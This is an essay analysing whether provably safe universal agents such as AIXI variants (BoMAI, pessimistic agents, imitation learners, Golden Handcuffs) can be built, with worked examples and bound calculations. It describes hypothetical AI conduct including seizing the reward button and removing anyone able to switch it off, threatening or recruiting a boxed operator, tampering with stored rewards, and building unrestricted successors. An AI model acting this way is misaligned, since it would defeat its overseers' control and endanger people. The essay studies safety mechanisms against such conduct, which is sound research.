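# Can provably safe universal agents be built? Evidence beyond the theorems

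## Universal agents and what it would mean to build a safe one

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action for an agent that knows the probabilities of its world. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, predicts a sequence from an unknown source by weighing every explanation that can be written as a computer program. AIXI and its relatives are universal agents because their designers assume almost nothing about the world except that some program, possibly using random numbers, could generate it.

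No computer can run AIXI. Researchers study it because they can prove things about it, and some have used it to design altered agents that provably avoid certain disasters. These proofs are about idealized agents, and a theorem alone cannot settle whether anyone can build one of the altered agents, or at least the part that prevents those disasters.

### The loop, the mixture and the prior

In each cycle of interaction, an agent picks an action a, and its environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or a line of text) and a numerical reward r. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to a next action, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines the agent's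 task as maximizing the expected sum of rewards over a lifetime of m cycles.

Textbook reinforcement learning methods typically assume that the agent can see the full state of its world, that what happens next depends only on the present state, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the universal setting as reinforcement learning without any of these assumptions.

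If the agent knew its environment, it would only have to calculate: go through the possible futures and take the action that leads to the best ones on average. A universal agent does not know its environment, so it spreads its belief over a whole class of candidates. Each candidate ν gets a positive weight w(ν), the weights add up to at most 1, and the agent's forecast for the next percept is the weighted average

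ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e),

where the sum runs over every ν in the class. This is a Bayesian mixture. When the percept e arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). Candidates that gave e a higher probability than the average gain weight, the others lose it, and a candidate that had ruled e out drops to zero for good.

The usual starting weight for an environment ν is w = 2^(-K), where K(ν) is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal computer (the reference machine). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds start with more weight than complicated ones, and every computable world starts with some. Hutter's own formula uses the lengths of programs directly. It sums 2^(-length) over all programs that reproduce the data, which gives the chance that a machine fed with coin flips would produce that data. The difference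 hardly matters, because every environment has a program about as short as its description length. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant, though it can be a large one.

AIXI is the agent that plans with this universal prior. Its rule for cycle t is

aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The formula, read from right to left, first adds up the rewards in each complete future up to cycle m and multiplies the total by the probability that the mixture ξ assigns to that future. It then works backwards, averaging over the environment's responses and maximizing over the agent's actions. The agent's next action is the one with the highest expected total reward. Learning needs no separate mechanism, because the history is already included in ξ and has reweighted the hypotheses.

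### Three hypotheses and two buttons

A toy case shows the machinery at work. An agent has a left and a right button, receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each press, and lives for two cycles. Its mixture holds three hypotheses. Under "Coin", a 2-bit program, every press pays 1 with probability one half. Under "Left pays", at 3 bits, the left button always pays and the right one never does. "Right pays" is the mirror image and takes 5 bits. (That two mirror-image worlds differ in length is an accident of the programming language, and real reference machines have such accidents too.)

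| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Share of total | Probability of reward 0 after pressing left | Share after seeing that 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2^(-2) = 8/32 | 8/13 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Left pays | 2^(-3) = 4/32 | 4/13 | 0 | 0 |
| Right pays | 2^(-5) = 1/32 | 1/13 | 1 | 1/5 |

At the start, pressing left has an expected reward of 8/13 and pressing right has 5/13. The second cycle adds an expected 9/13 whichever button the agent presses first, so it presses left. Suppose the reward is 0, which had a probability of 5/13 under the mixture. The update rule then produces the last column, where "Left pays" falls to 0, "Coin" rises to 4/5 and "Right pays" rises to 1/5.

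Now the agent chooses again. Left is worth 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.4, and right is worth 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1 = 0.6, so it presses right. The hypothesis with 1/5 of the weight determines this choice, because the buttons are equally good under "coin", which has the other 4/5.

### What the mixture guarantees

The basic theorem about mixtures concerns prediction, and its proof takes two lines. The measure of error is log loss: a forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened pays −log p, which in base 2 is a number of bits. Take any data x and any hypothesis ρ in the mixture with prior weight w. Then

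ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x) ≥ w · ρ(x),

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log ρ(x) − log w.

The inequality in the first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and the second line takes the negative logarithm of both sides. An appendix to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this argument. With w = 2^(-K), the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most K bits, however long the data. In the button example, "Right pays" has a normalised weight of 1/13, so the excess over its loss is at most log 13, about 3.7 bits. After the first press, the actual excess is about 1.4 bits.

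The proof doesn't require ρ to be true, and ρ may only be the best of a set of poor candidates in hindsight. If the true environment μ is in the mixture (the assumption of realizability), a further result holds. Hutter reports Solomonoff's proof that, for binary sequences, the expected squared errors of the mixture's probabilities sum over all time to at most about 0.35 times K(μ), up to an additive constant. Because this sum is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must tend to zero. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter argues from Occam's razor that weights of 2^(-K) are optimal, and shows that no other predictor can have significantly smaller bounds on its loss.

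These strong results for prediction do not carry over to action, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows with two small counterexamples. In one, a single action out of a very large set is always rewarded and the others never are. An agent that does not know the right action can only try them in some order, and in the worst case it tries all the wrong ones first. If naming the right action takes 20 bits, a predictor's excess loss is about 20 bits, while the agent may make about a million mistakes. In general, an agent's loss can reach 2^K where a predictor's is K.

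In Hutter's other, harsher example, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. There are two possible environments, which differ only in which action leads where. Any first action leads to hell in one of them, so no policy does well in both, and the agent can't try again. An agent that learns by trying things out has no protection against an environment with traps, however well it reasons afterwards about what happened.

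### Why a perfect reward maximiser is not thereby safe

Traps would be a problem even for an agent with exactly the right goal, but AIXI's goal causes a separate problem. The apparatus that issues the rewards is part of the environment, so an agent that learns its environment well also learns where rewards come from. Suppose that people press a reward button whenever they are pleased with the agent's work. The agent's experience so far fits both the hypothesis that pleasing people brings reward and the hypothesis that pressing the button does. The two predict different rewards only if the agent gains control of the button. If the button hypothesis is right, an agent that controls the button can get the maximum reward in every remaining cycle, unless someone takes the button back or switches the agent off. The agent's decision rule has no term that counts against removing anyone able to do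 so.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose to give. Better prediction makes this worse, since a more accurate model of the world is also a more accurate model of the reward channel. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Cole Wyeth considers it a merit of the model that it pursues only an explicit reward signal, because this makes it hard for a researcher to imagine that it is friendly.

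One reader of the announcement of AIXI Labs, which Wyeth founded, objected that the formalism builds this conclusion in. People who train real systems use reward as a signal to draw out the behaviour they want, and they keep episodes short and the reward channel fairly secure so that the signal works. AIXI solves a problem in which the reward never had to convey anything. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that existing systems will behave like AIXI. But it doesn't refute the result about the ideal agent, and anyone who hopes to build something close to that agent has to address that result.

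Researchers have therefore proposed modified designs. Some make the agent pessimistic, so that it gives weight to bad outcomes it cannot rule out and avoids the unfamiliar. Others have it hand control to a trusted mentor when it is unsure, or keep its behavior close to what a human would do. In each case the guarantee depends on one component, the safety device. Wyeth and Hutter instead change the goal, replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories, partly because people working on alignment may want to specify that function themselves. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. This widens the range of goals that the theory covers, but which goal would be safe remains an open question.

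### Two routes to a built system

The direct way to turn such a design into a machine is to approximate the entire agent. An engineer replaces the class of all programs with a class small enough to handle, samples possible futures instead of searching them exhaustively, and keeps the safety device in place. The result is a weaker version of the agent in the theorem, and every part of the proof has a counterpart in the code. A member of AIXI Labs, replying to comments on the lab's announcement, mentioned a startup called Q Labs that "literally wants to create AIXI", so the idea has commercial as well as academic backers.

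The alternative is to prove that a safety mechanism works for the ideal agent and then transfer only that mechanism to a system trained in the ordinary way, such as an agent built on a large language model. The hope is that if pessimism makes even an unboundedly capable planner safe, some form of pessimism will do the same for a trained network.

AIXI Labs, announced in July 2026, says it follows this plan. It aims to strengthen the technical case that artificial superintelligence would threaten human existence, and to prototype mitigations and get the leading AI companies to adopt them. For the mitigations, it draws mainly on Michael Cohen's work on safety guarantees for conservative variants of AIXI. In replies to the announcement, the team said that approximating AIXI is not part of its agenda and that, if anything, it would argue against training language models to become more like AIXI.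 The boundary between its agenda and approximating AIXI is not entirely clear, however, because the team already has a name, MC-AIXI-LLM, for a design in which a language model would propose the actions and write the reward programs for an AIXI-style planner, and one reply called language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

According to its advertisement for a research scientist, AIXI Labs is a London non-profit with a core team of three: Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. The new hire will help build its capacity for experiments "essentially from scratch" and report honestly where the mitigations hold up and where they fail. According to the announcement, practical versions will need somewhat new machine-learning science, and success seems plausible only if superintelligence takes a little longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy.

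Wyeth discusses in his essay why it is difficult to carry a device over from an ideal agent to a language model. A device that works on an ideal agent has access to the agent's forecasts, its weights over hypotheses, and its plan. A language model fresh from pretraining exposes probabilities for what comes next, but reinforcement learning then turns it into a policy whose planning, if there is any, nobody can read off. Wyeth concedes that the theory may overestimate how much access engineers will have, so the stand-ins he suggests are rough. For pessimism about ambiguity, he proposes a detector of unfamiliar inputs, perhaps combined with a mixture of expert models. For short-sightedness, he proposes training on short-term feedback only. Experiments would have to test whether anything from the proof carries over to these stand-ins.

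### Four questions for the evidence

A proposal on either route has to show whether any algorithm can compute the design, how much computation it needs to run, how much experience and human supervision it requires, and whether the safety guarantee still holds when an approximation replaces the ideal design.

AIXI is not computable. A program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity, K, from above by finding shorter and shorter descriptions, but there is no general way to tell when it has found the shortest. A safe variant that keeps the universal prior is also uncomputable, and one that drops the prior needs a new proof that its safety mechanism still works.

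An algorithm can exist and still need too much computation to run. With two actions and two possible percepts, AIXI's planning formula branches four ways in every cycle, so looking twenty cycles ahead means considering about a trillion futures. Lists of hypotheses grow just as fast. Aslanides and colleagues considered a mixture over every 6-by-6 grid of two kinds of tile, but gave up on it because the 2^36 grids, about 70 billion, would not fit in memory. These counts apply to exhaustive methods. Cleverer algorithms can do far better on restricted problems, and the evidence must show, among other things, how restricted those problems have to be.

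There is a trade-off between experience and supervision. An agent cannot learn to avoid a trap by falling into it, so the information has to come from somewhere else, and in several of the safe designs a mentor has to spend time providing it. An agent that always defers to its mentor can satisfy a safety theorem because it is as safe as the mentor, but it is useless. A guarantee therefore means little without a figure for how often the agent asks for help and how soon it stops asking.

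Whether a guarantee survives approximation is the hardest of the four to test. In the discussion below his essay, Wyeth grants that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, "at best". He expects that only guarantees that tolerate constant-factor errors have a chance of transferring, and he doubts that a precise match to human values is one of them.

The two-button example shows how an error that is minor for prediction can be serious for action. Suppose an engineer leaves out "Right pays", the longest program, to save memory. It had only a thirteenth of the initial belief, so forecasts for the first press barely change. After that press returns 0, however, "Coin" is the only hypothesis left, and the agent has no reason to prefer either button. Suppose instead that the missing hypothesis were one under which a second press on the left floods the building. The full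 mixture would give the flood a probability of one in five, and a pessimistic agent would avoid the left button. The trimmed mixture gives it zero, so even a pessimistic agent would have no reason to avoid that button. A trained network doesn't even have a list of hypotheses that an engineer could check for omissions.

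## Safety proofs for idealised agents

In the two-button example, a pessimistic agent could avoid the flood only if the flood was among its hypotheses. An ideal agent with the universal prior has every computable disaster among its hypotheses, including those no designer has thought of. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have used this fact to prove safety theorems for two agents, and have proved other kinds of guarantee for two more. All four designs use a mentor, and all four proofs assume realizability for the true environment, the true policy of the person the agent learns from, or both. Nearly every bound in these proofs depends on the prior weight w of the truth.

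### BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room

The oldest of the four is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's text on a screen and types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes of a fixed length and plans only for the current episode's reward. The operator can leave early, but the button that opens the door first ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for each remaining step. If the agent recruited the operator for a coup in the outside world, the episode would be over before the operator got outside, so the coup would not increase any reward the agent had planned for.

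In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses all the actions and the agent learns from what happens. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. The sum is finite because the agent's initial uncertainty (the entropy of its prior) is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that in the long run the agent's expected reward per episode at least matches the mentor's.

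A finite sum of squares is a weaker promise than it looks. The probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have squares with a finite sum, yet they themselves add up to infinity, so a mentor on that schedule would never quite be finished. A finite sum can also be enormous. In the appendix to the preprint, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the bound is

η · Ent(w) / (w(π) · w(μ)),

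where η is the constant of proportionality, Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator multiplies the prior weights of the mentor's true policy π and the true environment μ. If each of these has a weight of 2^(-50), the bound is about 10^30 times η times the entropy.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument about the door. The rewards of a finished episode sit in the computer's memory. One of the agent's hypotheses could be that its real reward is whatever that memory holds later, after an accomplice outside has had time to tamper with it. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this hypothesis predicts the same rewards as the correct one, so the agent has to rely on its prior to separate the two, because ordinary experience never will.

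BoMAI's prior gives more weight to world-models that use less memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine that can use an unlimited tape between episodes, but during an episode it can use only a second tape with a limited number of cells. Each of those cells reduces the model's prior weight by a constant factor. A model that simulates only the room during an episode and updates the outside world afterwards needs only enough cells for the contents of the room. A model in which the agent's words can affect the outside world and thereby change its reward during the episode has to track more than the room, so the prior should penalize it.

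That "should" is a formal assumption in the proof. Under it, any sufficiently accurate model needs more cells than the true model if it makes the current episode's rewards depend on what the agent's actions do outside the room. Given this, a severe enough penalty brings the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as one likes. For evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of trained agents on standard tasks, and found that among agents above the median, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This is a reasonable sign that modelling bigger things takes more memory. But the assumption covers every sufficiently accurate model in an infinite class, and a single dangerous one that needed no more cells than the true model would break it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information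 Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), an extended version of the work, still relies on this assumption.

A harsher penalty also raises the exploration bound, so the mentor may have to explore more. The true model needs cells too, so a harsher penalty lowers its weight w(μ), which is in the denominator of the bound. If describing the room takes 8,000 cells, or one kilobyte, halving the weight per cell multiplies the bound by something like 2^8000.

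The safety theorem covers only the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue without proof that BoMAI will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible, since a mentor can demonstrate it in the first few episodes. They also concede that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing rather than correct, and that it could threaten the operator with harm outside the room. They reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, but this assumes the operator stays calm.

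### Planning for the worst case

The pessimistic agent has no box, and its safety comes from how it handles its own uncertainty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, control its caution with one number β between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world-models by their current weight and takes them from the top until together they hold more than β of the total. It then follows the policy whose worst result across this set is best:

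argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world ν. With β = 0.95, the agent ignores at most the least likely 5% of its beliefs. A higher β takes in more far-fetched models, and with them more ways for an unfamiliar action to end badly.

An agent like this might never try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At every step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts instead of the agent if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor goes to 0, but they give no rate for either. They explain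 that regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses by having to learn, are impossible in environments this general because of traps like Hutter's heaven and hell.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within the time and memory that the agent's world-models may use. The designers need not know what E is. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ)),

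the agent never makes E happen for the first time. If E ever happens, a mentor's action brought it about first. The constant c depends on E.

The proof compares the true environment μ with an environment μ_E that is identical until E happens, after which every reward is 0. Because E is easy enough to compute, μ_E is also among the agent's hypotheses, with prior weight c · w(μ). Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio between their weights. The weight of μ is unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. With β close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays in the set of environments that the agent plans for. Any action that triggers E is worth 0 in μ_E, so the agent either finds a policy with a positive worst-case value or hands the step to the mentor.

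If the twin's prior weight is 2^(-100) and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β can be at most about 8 × 10^(-33). The agent must then be so pessimistic that a world-model with a weight of 10^(-32) is enough to block an action. Cohen and Hutter note that starting with a period of mentor-led steps would in practice greatly raise the weight of the true world-model. This makes the required β less extreme but requires work from the mentor.

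An example that Cohen and Hutter give for another purpose shows a subtler limit. The mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. If the mentor chose every action, an outside observer would probably never become 99% certain that the coin favours heads. With the pessimistic agent, the observer reaches that certainty with probability 1, whatever the value of β, because the agent learns to prefer heads.

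This result is consistent with the safety theorem only if the mentor usually takes the step that triggers E. E is easy to compute, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not take that step itself. Instead, the agent brings the count just short of triggering E, and the mentor then triggers it with an innocent coin flip. The theorem restricts who takes the final step much more than it restricts how the world reaches that point. This does no harm here, but some catastrophes build up over many steps, and a mentor who takes over near the end may not notice that the next ordinary action will complete one.

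### An imitator that asks when unsure

Another way to avoid the dangers of reward is to build an agent that imitates a human instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents such an agent. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so a learner that crashes a car can try again. The paper proves its guarantees for an environment without restarts, where the agent keeps learning while it acts.

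The imitator keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator. It uses a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all higher-ranked models, where α is a small number. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one model gives 60% to left and 40% to right, while another gives 50% to each. The imitator goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 40%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 10%.

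If θ is the probability of asking at each step and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α^(-3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The true demonstrator stays among the models that the imitator takes seriously with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely.

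Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a toy problem, so a bound can be compared with actual results. A travel agent, the demonstrator, recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and for each client and feature the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are therefore 3^12 = 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client quits when the recommendations clearly no longer follow the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10^(-14), the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three steps out of eight, so the imitator needed help with about 4% of requests.

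The theorem's bound is far looser than the run's result. With 17 actions, counting doing nothing, and w equal to 1/531,441 if all demonstrators start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50. The actual sum over a run was probably no more than about 487, since the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability itself. The run is encouraging evidence for the device, but the theorem doesn't explain its success, because the bound would hold even if the imitator asked at every step.

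The guarantee about bad events has the same problem. If an event has probability p under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks only like 1/log(1/p)³, with the same huge constant in front. With the travel agent's numbers, the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The guarantee does protect strongly against events that are strictly impossible under the demonstrator, except if the true demonstrator drops out of the set of candidates the imitator considers, which has a probability of at most about 5 × 10^(-9).

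Cohen and colleagues count the steep dependence on w as a weakness, and they don't know whether it can be improved. A more serious weakness, in their view, is that the theorems need a model class containing the true demonstrator and a well-chosen α, and choosing α well requires an estimate of w. No program is an exact model of a person, so the first requirement will fail in most real uses. They suggest that the best available approximation may be enough if it too gives bad events a low probability, but they have no theorem for that case.

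### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, which Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed in April 2026, is again a reward maximizer, but it doesn't need the special planning rule that the 2020 pessimistic agent did. It plans for the highest expected reward under a universal mixture, and its caution comes from the range of rewards that its hypotheses allow. All true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture includes worlds with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. An agent with a long record of good rewards therefore has much to lose from any scheme that might lead to −L.

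Let V be the expected discounted future reward of the agent's best plan under the mixture. A reward s steps ahead counts for γ^s, with γ a little below 1, and V is scaled so that a constant reward of r gives V = r. At step t, unless a mentor is already in charge, the agent follows these rules:

1. If V is −1 or less, a mentor takes the step.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(-1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. This is a rollout.
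3. In all other cases the optimizing policy acts.

No true reward is negative, so V can fall to −1 only when the mixture gives enough weight to worlds in which something terrible is about to start. The first rule is the safety device. The rollouts are there to teach the agent what its mentors could achieve. A mentor can be a person or program the designers trust.

#### What the regret bound measures

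At each step, compare the agent's expected future reward with what the best mentor would get from the same point onwards, and call the difference the shortfall. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for any ε > 0, the expected number of steps among the first T with a shortfall of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). For small ε this is a vanishing fraction of T, so the agent is eventually about as good as its best mentor nearly all the time. (Mentors whom the agent almost never picks for rollouts do not count.)

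The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the reward lost in rollouts against the error from running too few of them. If rollouts start with probability t^(-a) at step t, about T^(1 − a) of them start in the first T steps, and each may lose some reward. Rarer rollouts leave the agent less certain how well a mentor would do, and the part of the bound that covers this error grows like T^(2a). The two terms grow at the same rate when 1 − a = 2a, which gives a = 1/3 and a total of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithm.

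Regret always compares the agent with a mentor starting from the agent's current situation. In Hutter's hell, a mentor could do no better than the agent, so the shortfall would be 0. A regret bound can therefore hold even in environments with traps, but it doesn't protect the agent from falling into one.

The rollout schedule alone takes up a lot of mentor time. The following figures are for γ = 0.99.

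| Step t | Chance that a rollout starts | Length of a rollout in steps | Approximate share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 in 100 | 230 | 70% |
| 10^9 | 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| 10^12 | 1 in 10,000 | 460 | 4% |

An agent that makes one decision per second reaches step 10^9 after about 32 years, and by then a mentor is still in charge a quarter of the time. Human mentors could hardly keep this up, though it would be much less of a problem if the mentors were programs.

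#### Why the agent is never the first

The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that determines from a history whether E has just happened. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant that depends on the reference machine, the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor has.

The proof relies on a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of an agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history bit by bit from the beginning and halts exactly at the end. This is fairly high for most moments in a long history, because the program has to contain something like a count of the steps. Stopping at step 48,316,907, for example, takes at least 25 bits or so. But when E happens for the first time, a short program is enough. It checks for E after every step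 and halts when it first finds it, so its length is K(E) plus a constant.

Such a program can serve as the trigger in a doomsday world, which runs it alongside an ordinary world-model that fits the data. Rewards are the ordinary ones until the program halts, then −L forever. At the moment of halting, the doomsday world has fitted all the data so far exactly as well as the ordinary model, and its description is longer only by the halting program and a fixed piece of code that joins the two. The universal prior already contains all such worlds. At a moment with low stopping complexity, the mixture must therefore give doom a probability p that is not too small.

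With probability p the future is worth −L, and otherwise it is worth at most 1. So

V ≤ (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1) · p,

which is −1 or less whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of doom is enough. An action that completes E for the first time leads to just such a moment, and if L is large enough its value is −1 or less. Whenever the optimizing policy is allowed to act, the first rule implies that its best action is worth more than −1. That action therefore cannot be the one that triggers E.

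This is the booby-trapped twin from the 2020 proof with −L in place of 0. Some program halts at any given moment, but the agent does not expect doom at every step. Each time the history passes a point where a program would have halted and the rewards stay normal, the doomsday worlds that depend on that program are permanently ruled out. The probability that a randomly chosen program halts at a given point, summed over all the points in one history, is less than 1, so the agent can find only a limited number of moments very suspicious.

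A larger L also makes the agent wait for more than one precedent. The optimizing policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n · log²(n + 1) exceeds L · 2^(−K(E) − C). If L is a thousand times the minimum for safety, the optimizing policy will not cause any of roughly the first three dozen occurrences.

#### What the handovers could cost

A large L makes the agent safe against more events, but it also makes the first rule apply more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which it applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most

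L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This is a large improvement over bounds that grow with 1/w, like those for BoMAI and the imitator. If the true environment has a weight of 2^(-1000), then 1/w is about 10^301, while ln(1/w) is only 693.

L can make the bound impractically large. Suppose γ = 0.99, w = 2^(-1000), and L is the smallest value that guarantees safety against E. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L is about a million and the bound is about 7 × 10^10 steps, or a little over two years of mentoring at a thousand decisions per second. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, the bound is about 9 × 10^34 steps, which at the same speed would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the bound, whereas the world would have to become another thousand bits more complicated to have the same effect.

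Twenty bits is the length of two and a half characters of ordinary text, and the constant C may take up all of them before the description of the event begins. A hundred bits is about twelve characters, and a test for "someone has been seriously hurt" that works on raw camera images and action codes would almost certainly be longer than that.

The regret bound also depends on L. With one mentor and the same γ, w and 20-bit value of L, the largest term in the bound on the total squared shortfall is about 3 × 10^15 times T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total over T steps is at most T, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 3 × 10^46.

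All these figures are upper bounds, and real handovers could be far fewer, just as the imitator asked for help only a few hundred times when its theorem allowed it to ask constantly. Nobody can find out by running the ideal agent, because no algorithm can decide in general whether V has fallen to −1. An estimate would have to come from an approximation, which might not contain the doomsday worlds that make the agent safe.

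#### The limits that the designers state

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is incomputable. They suggest a version, modelled on the 2020 pessimistic agent, that defends only against events a program can recognise quickly, but say even this would be very slow. They also say experiments are needed to determine whether any value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance on real tasks.

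The device is also limited because it treats all novelty alike. If E is "the agent has proved a theorem that no mentor could prove", the safety theorem applies to it just as it does to a catastrophe. If L is large enough to block every catastrophe of a given complexity, the optimizing policy also can't be the first to bring about any equally simple success. The agent can still do better than its mentors by combining familiar things in ways that fit no short new description, but it is unclear how much better. More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, provided someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

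The mentors must therefore never cause the bad event E themselves. Once a mentor has caused it, the guarantee that the optimizing policy will not trigger E no longer holds, at least for the smallest L that the theorem allows. This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because a mentor takes over in a situation that the optimizing policy or another mentor has created. As in the coin example, an action that would be safe in the mentor's usual surroundings may complete something that began earlier. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible such mentors are.

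Their last worry is that the agent might build a successor that lacks the device. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may have no power over the successor. The safety theorem does cover the event "the agent has built an unrestricted successor" if a short enough program can recognise it in the history of actions and observations. But a successor could take many forms, and a program that recognises them all might be long, which would again require an enormous L.

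All four designs depend on mentors, and researchers have looked for ways around this. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argues that capable mentors can be costly or impractical at scale, and lets the agent do nothing instead. In each round, the agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy that works well on familiar inputs. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, a cautious learner can do well, with a bound that gets worse the more often inputs lie far from anything familiar. Plaut proves that if every input is that far away, no safe way to explore exists and the agent's regret must grow in proportion to time. This holds even though the model leaves out a difficulty that a universal agent would face, which is that each round can affect later ones. An agent that starts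 out knowing little about its world is close to the case where every input is unfamiliar, so abstaining is unlikely to replace the mentor when the agent needs one most.

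## Proofs about what no computer can calculate

The handover rule in Golden Handcuffs depends on V, the agent's expected future reward, which no computer can calculate exactly. This problem predates AIXI and applies even to an agent that only makes predictions.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's search for a formula that would give the degree to which evidence confirms a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took Carnap to be designing a "universal learning machine" and offered a proof that none could exist. Putnam required the machine to be a program and to eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate.

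Suppose that some program reads a string of bits and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. The following recipe produces a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far. (At the start there are none.)
2. If its probability for a 1 is above one half, write down 0. Otherwise write down 1.
3. Add the new bit to the string and go back to step 1.

Anyone who has the predictor can program this recipe, so its output is a computable pattern. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit on every symbol, while a predictor that ran the recipe would have zero loss.

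The recipe easily defeats Laplace's rule of succession. After t bits, k of them 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2). At the start this is 1/2, so the recipe writes 1. The probability is then 2/3, so the recipe writes 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The resulting sequence is the simple alternation 1010101…. A better predictor would predict the alternation, but the recipe would then write a different sequence. The program for the defeating sequence is never much longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a few lines that choose bits to contradict it.

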